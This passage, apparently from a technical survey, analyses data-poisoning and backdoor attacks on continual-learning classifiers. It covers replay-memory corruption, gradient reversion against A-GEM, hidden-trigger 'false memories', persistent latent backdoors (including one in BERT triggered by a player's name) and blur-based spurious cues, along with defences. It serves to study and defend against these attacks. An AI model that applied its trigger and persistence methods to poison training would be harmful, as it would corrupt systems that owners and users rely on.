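The attack is hard to notice from test accuracy on the current task, but checking labels by hand can reveal it. With the main settings, about five of 20 random images from a delivery would have wrong labels. At the lowest setting, the average would be one in 20, which a quick look could easily miss.

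Kang and colleagues tested a filter called a ν-SVM, which looks for outliers among the replayed images and discards a chosen share. It easily removed ordinary images with flipped labels. Under the attack, accuracy on past digit tasks still fell below 50% whether the filter discarded about 15%, 25% or 35% of the replayed images. On Split CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero. The filter worked best when it discarded about the same share of images as the attacker had mislabelled, but in practice the model's owner would not know that share.

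They also considered neural cleansing, which looks for a single pattern that turns any image into one chosen class. They argue that it can't find patterns that work only on their own images, and they cite earlier experiments instead of running new ones. Neither method examines the incoming task before the classifier and generator learn from it, so these results don't rule out catching the poison at that stage.

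### When the attacker corrupts stored examples

A learner that stores real images doesn't lose the patterns, so the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe shouldn't make it forget. But it could still store poisoned images and replay them. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* offers some evidence on whether this harms ordinary accuracy. It tests four learners that store examples (DER, DER++, ER-ACE and GEM) against three backdoor attacks on three image collections, for a total of 36 combinations.

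In 27 of the 36 cases, final accuracy on clean images stayed within 5 points of the clean run. In eight, it fell by more than 5 points, including a drop from 65.0% to 36.8% for ER-ACE on Tiny-ImageNet. In the other, poisoning apparently raised DER++'s accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 39.8% to 61.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and that implausible gain suggests that chance or a change in the set-up can move results by 20 points. Backdoor attacks also aim to preserve accuracy on clean images, so this is a weak test of poison designed to cause forgetting.

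More targeted changes can do greater harm. When Kluss and Bunzel replaced all the images of one CIFAR-10 task with images from the next, forgetting of the altered task reached about 25% in learners including iCaRL and ER-ACE.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, let the attacker edit the replay memory directly. Their model learns in four stages to sort network connections into normal traffic and seven kinds of attack. It stores 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples in each class and replays them later. The attacker cannot see the model, but gives every stored example a random wrong label after each stage.

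Final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% with the smallest store and 0.52% with the largest. Ariffin and colleagues call the size of the store the "poison rate", but the attacker mislabelled the whole store in every test ($q = 1$ in the calculation above). Their 1% result therefore does not show that corrupting 1% of the store destroys the model.

The same model's score without any replay, 0.52%, helps explain the collapse. The two classes from the last stage make up 0.52% of the test connections, so a model that recognized only those two would get exactly this score. Ariffin and colleagues also report macro-F1, which weights all eight classes equally. It was 0.21 after the attack, close to what a model would get by recognizing two classes well and none of the others. This suggests that the corrupted memory destroyed the old knowledge and left the new knowledge mostly intact, although Ariffin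 and colleagues conclude that the poisoned model can no longer learn even the current stage.

An attack might do less damage to a deployed detector, which would see normal traffic all the time. In this test, normal traffic appeared only in the first stage. When Ariffin and colleagues included it in every stage, the model without replay ended at 77% accuracy, but they did not repeat the attack under those conditions. They used only one data set and one random seed. They also didn't test corrupting only part of the memory, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong labels a detector could withstand.

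An attacker who can write to the memory has more access than a data supplier, and is more like a malicious employee or someone who has broken into the storage system. Protecting the memory's contents may not be enough, because Sharshar and colleagues found that an attacker who controls which stored examples a learner replays can worsen forgetting without changing any data.

### Reversing the direction that the memory protects

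A-GEM, a faster version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, never trains on the memory directly. It computes a single reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from the stored examples and, when the new task's gradient $g$ conflicts with it, replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\langle g_{\text{ref}},g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}\,g_{\text{ref}} \qquad\text{when } \langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle<0,$$

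which removes the part of the step that would harm the old tasks.

An attacker who could reverse $g_{\text{ref}}$ would make this protection work against the old task. Suppose the true reference gradient is $(1,0)$ and the new gradient is $(-1,1)$, so an ordinary step would raise the old loss. A-GEM normally changes the new gradient to $(0,1)$, which leaves the old loss unchanged for a small step. If the reference is reversed to $(-1,0)$, A-GEM detects no conflict and allows the harmful step. If the new gradient is instead $(1,1)$, which would help the old task, A-GEM uses the reversed reference to remove the helpful part.

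Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested attacks on this memory in *Attacking Lifelong Learning Models with Gradient Reversion*. They first altered the stored examples with FGSM and PGD, two standard methods for making a trained model misclassify an input. A-GEM still performed well on earlier tasks, and label smoothing, which trains a model to give less confident answers, reduced the remaining harm. Gradient reversion, an attack designed to target A-GEM, was more effective.

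Guo and colleagues suspect that the standard methods did little because they target ordinary models. A more specific reason may be that A-GEM doesn't train on its stored examples, but uses them only to compute a reference gradient. An altered image that keeps its correct label still gives a gradient that favours the right answer, so the reference may remain useful even when the model misclassifies the image. Corrupting the stored examples can remove A-GEM's protection against forgetting, but it can't directly train the model to give wrong answers, whereas mislabelled examples in experience replay can.

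These experiments cover one method from several years ago, so they are weak evidence about current systems. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025) reports that adversarial training, a defense that teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly, speeds up forgetting in learners that store old examples. This training also works less well than it does when all the data are available at once, because the memory holds too few old examples.

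## Testing for false memories triggered by a hidden pattern

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a hidden pattern to a later task's training data, then add the same pattern to images from an earlier task. If the model has learned to link the pattern to a wrong label, it may give that label to the earlier images too, while its ordinary test scores stay normal. Umer and colleagues tested this in 2020 and called the learned link a false memory, by analogy with people who misremember an event after hearing misleading accounts of it.

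### How the model learns the link

Umer and colleagues attacked a small EWC network that learned five tasks of handwritten digits. The attacker added a trigger, a gray square of 3 by 3 pixels, to the lower right corner of 1% of the images in a poisoned task and gave those images a false label. On shuffled digits the false label was always 0. On Split MNIST it was the first digit of each pair, so a marked 3 was labeled 2. The attacker never altered the first task, which was the target.

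During a poisoned task, the marked, mislabelled images are part of the new data, and EWC's penalty does little to stop the network from learning the trigger. The corner of an ordinary digit image is black, so its pixels have the value 0 and the weights leading from them don't affect the output. EWC therefore gives those weights an importance of zero, and the attacker can use them to teach the network to link the mark to the wrong label.

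Umer and colleagues argue that EWC then preserves the link, because a method designed to retain what a model has learned also retains misinformation. This is plausible, but it may overstate how strongly EWC protects the link. EWC averages a weight's importance over all the images in a task, so a weight that matters only for the 1% of images with the trigger gets a hundredth of the importance it would have if it mattered equally for every image.

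Their experiments don't show whether the model would forget the misinformation over time, although they write that it will not. The attacker always poisoned the last task, and they tested the model right afterwards, without training it on a clean task in between.

### How often the gray square worked

Umer and colleagues put the square on 10%, 25% or 50% of the first task's test images and reported accuracy on the whole mixture. If $s$ is the share of images with the trigger, this accuracy is

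$$A(s)=(1-s)\,A_{\text{plain}}+s\,A_{\text{trig}},$$

where $A_{\text{plain}}$ is the poisoned model's accuracy on images without the trigger and $A_{\text{trig}}$ is its accuracy on images with it. The last column of the table uses this formula to work out $A_{\text{trig}}$ from the mixture with $s=0.5$. All figures are accuracies on the first task, in percent.

| Data | Tasks poisoned | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger on half | Poisoned model, trigger on all (calculated) |
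|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | last four | 97.8 | 98.0 | 68.6 | 39 |
| Shuffled digits | last two | 97.8 | 98.0 | 90.4 | 83 |
| Shuffled digits | last one | 97.8 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 85 |
| Split MNIST | last four | 98.1 | 98.6 | 76.1 | 54 |
| Split MNIST | last two | 98.1 | 98.3 | 76.0 | 54 |
| Split MNIST | last one | 98.1 | 96.4 | 75.1 | 54 |

On shuffled digits, an attacker who poisoned only the last task had limited success, since the model still classified about 85% of the marked images correctly. Shuffling moves parts of the digits into the corner, so the square is probably a less reliable cue than on Split MNIST, where the corner stays black in every task.

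The 54% on Split MNIST is closer to full success than it looks. The false answer for the first task is 0, and 46% of that task's test images are 0s. If the marked images included both digits, a perfect attack would still leave 46% correctly classified.

Umer and colleagues write that the attacker can control the amount of forgetting by varying the share of marked test images. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that this changes only the mixture of images while the model stays the same. Poisoning only the last Split MNIST task did slightly more damage because accuracy on unmarked images fell to 96.4%. Umer and colleagues suggest that the extra damage arose because the trigger was then linked to a single false label, but the calculated accuracy on marked images is almost the same in all three cases.

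### Getting past generative replay with a faint frame

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, the 2021 follow-up, the attacker takes a few images from the target task, adds a trigger and a false label to each, and hides them in the data for later tasks. Unlike the attack on EWC, this requires examples of the target task.

Replay doesn't cancel out these examples, because the replayed images lack the trigger. The network can learn both that an ordinary 7 is a 7 and that a 7 with the trigger is a 0. Poison that makes up 1% of the new data is only 0.2% of the training signal during the fifth task.

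The follow-up also replaces the gray square with a faint frame around the digit. The attacker raises the frame's pixels from 0 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change too small for a person to see. The frame that Umer and Polikar tested in 2022 is five pixels wide. If it runs along the edge of the image, it covers 460 of the 784 pixels, so the network can combine many tiny changes into a strong signal. For color photographs, the attacker brightens each pixel by at most 0.01.

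In the 2021 experiments, the attacker poisoned every task except the first. A year later, Umer and Polikar poisoned only the last task, again at a rate of 1%, and added datasets of house numbers and photographs. At test time, they put the trigger on every image from the first task except those of class 0, the answer the attacker wanted. The table gives the models' accuracy on that task, in percent.

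| Learner and data | Setting | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotation MNIST | domain-incremental | 88 | 10 |
| SI, Rotation MNIST | domain-incremental | 88 | 14 |
| Generative replay, Rotation MNIST | domain-incremental | 95 | 11 |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | domain-incremental | 96 | 46 |
| Generative replay, Split SVHN | domain-incremental | 63 | 14 |
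| Generative replay, Split CIFAR-10 | domain-incremental | 81 | 40 |
| Generative replay, Rotation MNIST | class-incremental | 73 | 8 |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | class-incremental | 84 | 43 |

An accuracy of 10% on Rotation MNIST means that the attack worked almost perfectly. About a tenth of the images are 0s, which carry no trigger, and the model still classifies them correctly. It classifies nearly all the others as 0s too. On Split MNIST, where the first task has only two digits, the same behaviour gives an accuracy of about 46%.

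Poisoning the last task alone was nearly as effective as poisoning all four later tasks. With SI on Rotation MNIST, first-task accuracy fell to 14% when only the last task was poisoned and to 11% when all four were. With EWC, it fell to about 10% in both cases.

The SVHN result is harder to interpret because the clean model scored only 63% on a choice between two digits. Umer and Polikar report that the poisoned model gave the false answer for 98% of the triggered images, but a model that weak would probably misclassify many of them without an attack. Umer and Polikar did not report how often a clean model gives the same answer.

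They also didn't test whether the faint frame survives resizing or image compression, which could weaken it in a deployed system.

### Has the model forgotten anything?

In the 2020 experiments, the poisoned model mostly kept its old knowledge. The trigger changed its answers, but it classified ordinary images about as well as a clean model. The result is therefore a false memory rather than targeted forgetting. The attacks in the PACOL paper, by contrast, lower accuracy on ordinary images, which is forgetting in the usual sense.

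The largest drop that suggests real forgetting, from 98.1% to 96.4%, came when the attacker poisoned the last Split MNIST task. Umer and colleagues give no margin of error, so the drop may be due to chance.

The 2021 and 2022 results don't show whether the poisoned model forgot the first task or acquired a false memory. For that task, both papers compare a clean model on ordinary images with a poisoned model on triggered ones, so the model and the images change at the same time. On ordinary images from the other tasks, the poisoned model's accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of the clean model's. The same is probably true of ordinary images from the first task, but neither paper reports that figure.

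A tester needs four accuracies on the old task to tell the two effects apart:

| | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | $a$ | $c$ |
| Poisoned model | $b$ | $d$ |

$$\text{forgetting}=a-b,\qquad \text{effect of the false memory}=(b-d)-(a-c).$$

The term $a-c$ measures how much the pattern harms an unpoisoned model. Suppose, for example, that $a=96$, $b=95$, $c=90$ and $d=10$. The model has forgotten 1 point, and the false memory accounts for 79. Comparing only $a$ with $d$ would make it look as if the model had forgotten 86 points.

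Testing the trigger on a clean model is especially important when the trigger is large or when any wrong answer counts as a success. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) uses a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard and counts every error on triggered images as a success. The checkerboard might cover part of the object, which could cause some errors even without poisoning. A tester should therefore also record which wrong answers the model gives, because a false memory with one target label produces mostly that label, while covering part of the object would usually produce a mix of wrong labels.

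An owner who doesn't know the trigger can measure only $b$ and, with a clean model for comparison, $a$. These measurements can reveal forgetting but not a backdoor.

Retraining on genuine old examples can restore a forgotten task, but it may not remove a false memory. A model with a false memory already classifies those examples correctly, and none of them contains the trigger, so retraining on them does little to change its response to the trigger.

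### How long ordinary backdoors last

Later training can weaken a backdoor just as it weakens other knowledge. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo and colleagues put three existing kinds of backdoor into the first of five Split CIFAR-10 tasks, then trained the network on the remaining tasks with learning without forgetting (LwF) or generative replay. In their example, the network at first labeled a picture of a dog with a trigger as "cat". After a few more tasks, it labeled the picture "dog", and heat maps showed that the part of the image influencing its answer had shifted from the trigger to the dog's face.

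Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors don't persist. Attack success clearly fell as training continued, but their averages suggest that the backdoors did not disappear. With LwF, the three attacks succeeded on 73% to 75% of triggered images, averaged over all five tasks. Even if an attack worked every time when tested after the first task, its success rate must have averaged at least 66% over the other four.

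These results count against the claim that a continual learner will keep any misinformation it has learned, and they show that the timing of an attack matters. Umer and Polikar describe attacking the first task after all the others as the hardest case for the attacker. The target task is long past by then, but they also test the false link just after the learner has picked it up, when it has had little chance to forget it.

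### Making a backdoor persist

Guo and colleagues designed two backdoors to survive longer. Both require much more access than supplying data.

In the "blind" version, the attacker plants malicious code in the software that computes the loss. The code creates triggered examples during training and trains the model to give the false answer. The code can run in every task, so the model may keep relearning the link between the trigger and the false answer. The attack's high success rate therefore doesn't show how long a backdoor lasts once the attacker stops.

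The "latent" version is a better test of persistence because the attacker controls training during only one task, and training on all the others is normal. The attacker estimates which neurons matter most for that task, using the same Fisher information as EWC. The attacker then selects most of the top 2%, shifts their weights slightly, and trains the network on triggered images.

The backdoor lasts because it is placed in important neurons, which change little during later tasks. When Guo and colleagues trained a network with A-GEM, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over the later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random ones. The network also used largely different neurons for different tasks. When they placed the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail during the second task, which is good evidence that its location made it last.

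Tests of the latent backdoor covered six learning methods, two kinds of network and three sets of images. The attacker placed a small black square on 5% of the first task's images. Success rates ranged from 82% to 95% across the 36 combinations, and each method averaged roughly 90% or slightly more. The methods included EWC, SI, LwF, A-GEM and generative replay, so neither penalties nor replay removed the backdoor. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 4 to 5 points in most groups of tests.

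The attack also worked on text. Guo and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to sort newsgroup posts over ten tasks. In the first task, they added the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to 10% of the hockey posts so that the model would classify posts containing his name as baseball. The trigger worked 93% of the time on average and 85% after the last task.

An outside training firm could have this kind of access, and so could anyone who publishes a model that others download and train further. In *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also describe attackers who put a backdoor into a pretrained model before its new owner teaches it more classes. Guo and colleagues report that a modified version of their backdoor largely survived two existing defences.

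Their results may not extend to class-incremental learning, because they told the model which task it faced. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, the neurons that matter for a task do not stay stable in the class-incremental setting, and earlier attacks succeed much less often there. The paper introduces an attack that relies on the network's early layers, which change less. The attacker trains a surrogate on a sequence of substitute tasks and looks for one trigger that works at every stage. The attack's success rate remained high after the last task.

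### Persistence with 25 correctly labelled images

A data supplier can also create a lasting backdoor, at least in some learners. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025), in *Attack on Prompt*, attacked prompt-based learners. These learners keep a large pretrained image model fixed and learn small sets of numbers, called prompts, which they feed into the model along with the image. Most of these learners choose the prompts that best match each image.

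The attacker supplies the images for one class and alters 25 of them, by at most 16/255 per pixel, without changing their labels. The attacker can't see the victim's model or the other suppliers' data. To design the trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate learner on a public dataset, alternating between improving the trigger and teaching the surrogate new classes, so the trigger has to keep working as the prompts change.

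Nguyen and colleagues split 200 image classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and poisoned one class in the first task. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class after the last task.

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
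| L2P-PGP | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |

The poisoned images made up 0.1% of the data, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1 point at most. Most of the backdoors barely weakened over 19 clean tasks. CODA-Prompt was the exception, probably because it combines all its prompts for every image instead of choosing a few, so clean prompts still influence its answer to an image with the trigger.

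The new method used repeated retraining to design the trigger for a changing model. On a set of bird photographs, it succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered images. An earlier method without this step succeeded on 10% to 58%, depending on the learner and the surrogate data. The new method also used a different loss function, so the repeated retraining may not explain the whole gain.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their triggers on clean models, a control that Umer and colleagues left out. Triggers optimized with the usual loss function made clean models choose the attacker's class in 34% to 97% of cases, so they were working partly as ordinary evasion attacks, which don't need a false memory. Nguyen and colleagues then used a loss that raises the score of the attacker's class without pushing down the others. The new triggers never made the clean models choose the attacker's class, but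 still worked on poisoned ones.

The attack is easier to notice at test time than during training because Nguyen and colleagues made the trigger three times as strong on test images. A pixel could change by up to 48/255, or almost a fifth of its range. The fixed pretrained model may also help the backdoor last, because later training can't alter most of the network. Success rates might differ in a learner that updates all its parameters.

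### Overpowering the trigger with a decoy

The doctoral dissertation *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) proposes a defence against faint triggers. The attacker has to keep the trigger faint so that nobody sees it, but the model's owner can train the model on a random, clearly visible pattern, called a decoy, which should influence the model's answers more than the hidden trigger does.

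The defence tries to make the model classify triggered images correctly despite the poison, without finding or removing poisoned images. For this to work, the model presumably has to learn the decoy together with correct labels, and the owner has to add the decoy to incoming images so that it can compete with the trigger.

A later journal article, also called *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), reports considerably better robustness on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The tests covered learners that replay stored examples and learners that replay generated ones. The owner doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker has chosen, or the trigger's shape, size or position, which is an advantage over defences that must first find the trigger.

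But the defence assumes that the trigger is imperceptible and weaker than the decoy. The gray square from 2020 is visible, which breaks the first assumption, and an attacker who knows about the defence could break the second by choosing a stronger pattern. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker already uses a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time. Guo and colleagues' latent backdoor poses a different problem because the attacker also changes the network's weights directly.

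A visible trigger is easier for a person to notice, so the decoy could still make an attack riskier for the attacker. The added risk depends on whether anyone inspects the images. When 1% of the images in a delivery carry the trigger, someone who inspects 100 at random has about a 37% chance of seeing no marked images.

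## Testing the effect of one corrupted task on past and future learning

An attacker without the model's weights or data from other tasks has to use cruder methods to make the model do worse on ordinary inputs, and not only on those with a trigger. Pawlak and colleagues tested some of the crudest by degrading the images of one task with standard filters, leaving the labels correct, and measuring accuracy on the tasks before and after it.

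The filters come from a public collection for testing trained classifiers. They include blur, noise, low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The learners had to choose among all classes and stored no old examples. CIFAR-10 had five tasks of two classes each, and the third was poisoned. CIFAR-100 had a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten classes each, and the fourth was poisoned.

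### How blurring half the classes misleads the model

One version of the attack blurs every image in the task. Another, called BAIT, blurs the images in only half of the classes. Suppose a task consists of deer and dogs, and every deer picture is blurred. The network can then sort the training images perfectly by sharpness, without learning what either animal looks like. The test images are all sharp, so the network will tend to label deer as dogs.

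Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls such a cue a local spurious feature, because it predicts the labels within one task but not across the whole sequence. Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, describe the problem in logical terms. Let $g$ be the true rule ("the animal is a deer") and $c$ the false cue ("the picture is blurred"). If every deer picture has both properties and every dog picture has neither, a learned rule $r$ fits the task perfectly whenever

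$$g\wedge c\;\Rightarrow\; r\;\Rightarrow\; g\vee c.$$

The rule must output "deer" when both properties are present and must not output it when both are absent. Both $g$ and $c$ do this, so nothing in the task's own data favours the true rule, and sharpness may be easier to learn.

The damage can spread to other tasks because their ordinary images are sharp too. A model that treats sharpness as evidence for "dog" may also label ships and trucks as dogs. The errors Pawlak and colleagues recorded on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. At the end of training, the model almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted its sharp partner far too often. The network still separated the classes internally, but the boundaries between them had shifted slightly, and the shift carried over into later tasks.

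### Which tasks lost accuracy

The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Each cell lists the results for clean training, blur on all of the task's classes, and blur on half of them, in that order. The figures for earlier CIFAR-100 tasks are calculated from the other columns and may be off by about 0.2.

| Learner and data | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
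|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 / 0.1 / 46.2 | 93.4 / 94.1 / 93.8 | 92.4 / 93.1 / 92.7 | 93.1 / 74.9 / 83.8 |
| Joint training, CIFAR-100 | 71.3 / 1.0 / 36.0 | 68.1 / 69.7 / 68.8 | 66.5 / 67.1 / 66.6 | 68.1 / 57.4 / 62.6 |
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | 50.2 / 39.9 / 41.9 | 62.3 / 59.1 / 43.8 | 63.9 / 65.4 / 50.2 | 60.5 / 57.8 / 46.0 |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | 61.7 / 45.5 / 44.3 | 30.6 / 17.3 / 23.5 | 69.7 / 68.6 / 62.3 | 48.8 / 39.1 / 39.9 |
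| EWC, CIFAR-10 | 20.0 / 4.2 / 16.7 | 11.6 / 15.0 / 3.7 | 24.0 / 29.5 / 24.9 | 18.2 / 18.6 / 14.8 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 35.9 / 25.6 / 22.4 | 17.7 / 19.0 / 18.3 | 57.2 / 57.4 / 56.8 | 33.9 / 32.9 / 31.8 |

The main difference between joint and sequential training is which tasks the poisoning affects, and the averages in the last column don't show this. When every class in the poisoned CIFAR-100 task was blurred, joint training lost 10.7 points overall and learning without forgetting (LwF) lost 9.7. But all of joint training's loss was on the poisoned task, while about two thirds of LwF's loss came from the three earlier tasks.

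Joint training includes sharp images of all the other classes alongside the blurred ones, so the model can't use sharpness to identify one class. It still learns to use blur to identify the poisoned classes, so it fails to recognize sharp images of them.

Only the CIFAR-10 results clearly support Pawlak and colleagues' conclusion that blurring half the classes is a stronger attack than blurring every class, even though it alters fewer images. On CIFAR-100, the two attacks did about equal damage overall, but blurring every class hurt the earlier tasks more and blurring half hurt the later ones more. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, blurring every class lowered performance on earlier tasks by 10.5 points and on later tasks by 7.3, compared with 5.5 and 3.9 for blurring half.

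When every class is blurred, blur can't help tell the task's classes apart, so a false cue can't explain the damage. A more likely cause is that LwF uses the new task's images to preserve old behaviour, an approach *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes as vulnerable when the kind of image changes between tasks. Here LwF preserves the old model's outputs on blurred images, but the tests use sharp ones. LwM, a related method that also uses the old model's outputs, lost about as much accuracy as LwF.

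On CIFAR-10, blurring both classes of the poisoned task slightly raised EWC's overall accuracy, while blurring one class lowered it by 3.4 points. On CIFAR-100, EWC lost only one or two points. These small losses don't show that EWC resists the attack, because it forgot most of the earlier tasks even without an attack. The attack did reduce the little accuracy that remained on those tasks. Right after the poisoned CIFAR-10 task, blurring one class had cut it from 22.2% to 6.3%.

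Using five different corruptions generally damaged the other tasks less than using one. With LwF on CIFAR-100, for example, when the attacker corrupted every class, the earlier tasks lost 3.2 points with five filters and about 13 with blur alone.

### Why most of the task must be corrupted

The attack works only if the attacker corrupts nearly all the images in the affected classes. Pawlak and colleagues varied the share of corrupted images and the severity of the corruption. Corrupting at least 90% of each affected class lowered accuracy even at milder levels, while corrupting smaller shares caused negligible loss even at the highest severity.

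The example of the deer and dogs suggests why. Suppose that the task has equal numbers of both and that a share $s$ of the deer pictures is blurred. A model that sorts by sharpness alone gets the remaining sharp deer wrong, which is a share

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

of all the training images. With $s=1$ the model makes no errors, so training gives it no reason to learn anything else. With $s=0.8$ it gets 10% of the images wrong, and it can correct those errors only by learning what deer look like.

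Lesort found a similar pattern using small coloured squares as the false cue. Some methods designed to ignore false cues did better than plain training and replay when every training image had a square whose colour matched its label, but plain training and replay did best when at most 75% of the images had one.

This requirement rules out an attacker who can slip only a few images into a large collection, but not a supplier who provides all the images for some of a task's classes. The same corruption can happen by accident, for example if the images for one class come from an out-of-focus camera.

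### The first task is the most sensitive

On CIFAR-10, poisoning the first task harmed later learning most. An older experiment on ordinary training suggests a reason. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal rate. Blur introduced late in training had little or no effect.

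Blur also did more lasting harm than replacing the images with random noise, and scrambling the labels did almost no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues explain that the network still learns from blurred images, but part of what it learns is that images contain no fine detail. If a continual learner's first task is blurred, its early layers may likewise not learn to detect the fine detail that later tasks need.

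Pawlak and colleagues consider this a minor threat because the owner usually has more control over the first task than over later ones. Their detector also depends on a clean task near the start.

In their experiments, the stored examples that protected the other tasks were all clean. Busch and colleagues gave every task its own false cue. Their network had to recognize scenes that contained a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, every such scene also contained a blue object, in the second a metal one, and in the third a large one. The table gives accuracy on scenes where these cues were uninformative and guessing would score 50%.

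| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 95.7 |
| One task at a time, keeping all earlier data | 72.6 |
| One task at a time, storing 100 images | 51.0 |
| One task at a time, with EWC | 50.0 |

The first two learners had the same data by the end, so the difference must come from the order of training. A network that first learns a false cue apparently has trouble unlearning it, even when later examples contradict it.

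Joint training isn't always safe either. In a second version of the test, each cue appeared only in the positive examples of its own task, so no image contradicted the cue. All the learners then scored about 50%, including the one trained on all the tasks at once.

### Does a stronger penalty help?

When Pawlak and colleagues raised the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, their attack did more damage to earlier tasks and less to later ones. In contrast, a stronger penalty slightly weakened BrainWash.

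A third set of results comes from research on accidental bias. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) trained networks on two tasks and made half of one task's classes mostly grey and the other half mostly coloured. To measure how much the model relied on this false cue, they counted how often changing only the colour of a correctly classified image led to a wrong answer.

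| | Pawlak and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | LwF | EWC | several, including LwF and EWC |
| Model knows which task it faces | no | yes | yes |
| Altered images | half of one task's classes, blurred | all of the last task, optimized noise | half of one task's classes, mostly grey |
| Time of measurement | after two more clean tasks | right after the poisoned task | after the second of two tasks |
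| What they measured | lost accuracy | forgetting and accuracy | reliance on the false cue |
| Stronger penalty, earlier tasks | more damage | slightly less damage | less reliance |
| Stronger penalty, later tasks | less damage | not tested | more reliance |

The penalty in the first column must be LwF's, because the losses at $\lambda=10$ match those for LwF on CIFAR-100 with half the classes blurred. LwF's penalty, unlike EWC's, depends on the poisoned images, so strengthening this penalty may give the poison more influence. But Lee and colleagues also tested LwF, and in their experiments a stronger penalty protected the earlier task.

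How damage is measured probably explains more of the disagreement, since a more strongly protected learner has more old knowledge to lose. At $\lambda=10$, accuracy on the earlier tasks was 23.5% after the attack. The learner with $\lambda=1$ lost only 3.1 points, but its final accuracy would be higher only if its clean accuracy had been above 26.6%. A stronger penalty may therefore increase the accuracy loss and still leave the model better at its old tasks. Lee and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting only images that the model initially classifies correctly.

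How a poisoned task affects later ones depends on when it occurs. In the two-task experiments, the model learned the false cue in the first task, without any penalty, and a strong penalty then preserved it during the second. Lesort points out that a method like EWC assigns high importance to weights that use a false cue, and so resists correcting them. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned the fourth task, which the model was already learning under a penalty, so a stronger penalty also limited how much of the cue it learned. Lee and colleagues suspected the same effect in a longer sequence, where false cues in the middle tasks sometimes had little influence on the last task when the penalty was strong.

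A stronger penalty is a poor general defence against false cues. The owner usually doesn't know which tasks contain one, and although the penalty may reduce the effect of a late cue, it makes an early one harder to correct. Lee and colleagues could still detect the first task's colour bias after nine more tasks without it, especially in learners that favoured stability.

### Attacking a task before the model learns it

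Pawlak and colleagues harmed later tasks without aiming at any particular one. Kluss and Bunzel try to stop the model from learning a chosen task, which they call the victim. They use the term "learning blockers" for data that interfere with learning either the poisoned task or a later one. In their example, a cancer detection system can't learn to recognize a newly discovered cancer because someone tampered with an earlier update.

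They write that nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before, but Pawlak and colleagues had already measured damage to later tasks. The choice of a specific victim is new.

Each task in their experiments contains a single class. Two of the six attacks simply exchange data. Suppose that the model learns the digit 2 before the digit 9, and that the attacker wants to stop it from learning 9:

$$\text{exchanged labels: } (x_2,2)\to(x_2,9), \qquad \text{exchanged images: } (x_2,2)\to(x_9,2).$$

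In the first attack, the model learns to label pictures of 2s as 9s before it sees a real 9. In the second, it learns to label pictures of 9s as 2s, and later has to learn to label such pictures as 9s.

The other four attacks keep the labels and alter the images slightly. The attacker trains a copy of the model and uses its gradients to find a changed image $x'$ close to the original $x$:

$$\text{attraction: } \min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le 6} L(x',y_{\text{other}}), \qquad \text{repulsion: } \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le 6} L(x',y_{\text{other}}).$$

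Here $y_{\text{other}}$ is the label of the other task in the pair. Attraction makes the images resemble that task in the model's internal representation, so that the model confuses the two. Repulsion is meant to push the images so far from that task that learning them requires a large parameter change, which the learner's protection against forgetting should resist. For each method, the attacker alters either the victim task's images or those of the task before it.

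Attraction and repulsion may differ less in practice than in theory. As published, both take steps that lower the loss for the other label, and the only difference is that repulsion keeps the candidate with the highest loss. The changes to the images are also not especially small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the limit allows about 0.11 per colour value, more than three times the usual 8/255.

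### Wrong labels worked better than subtle changes

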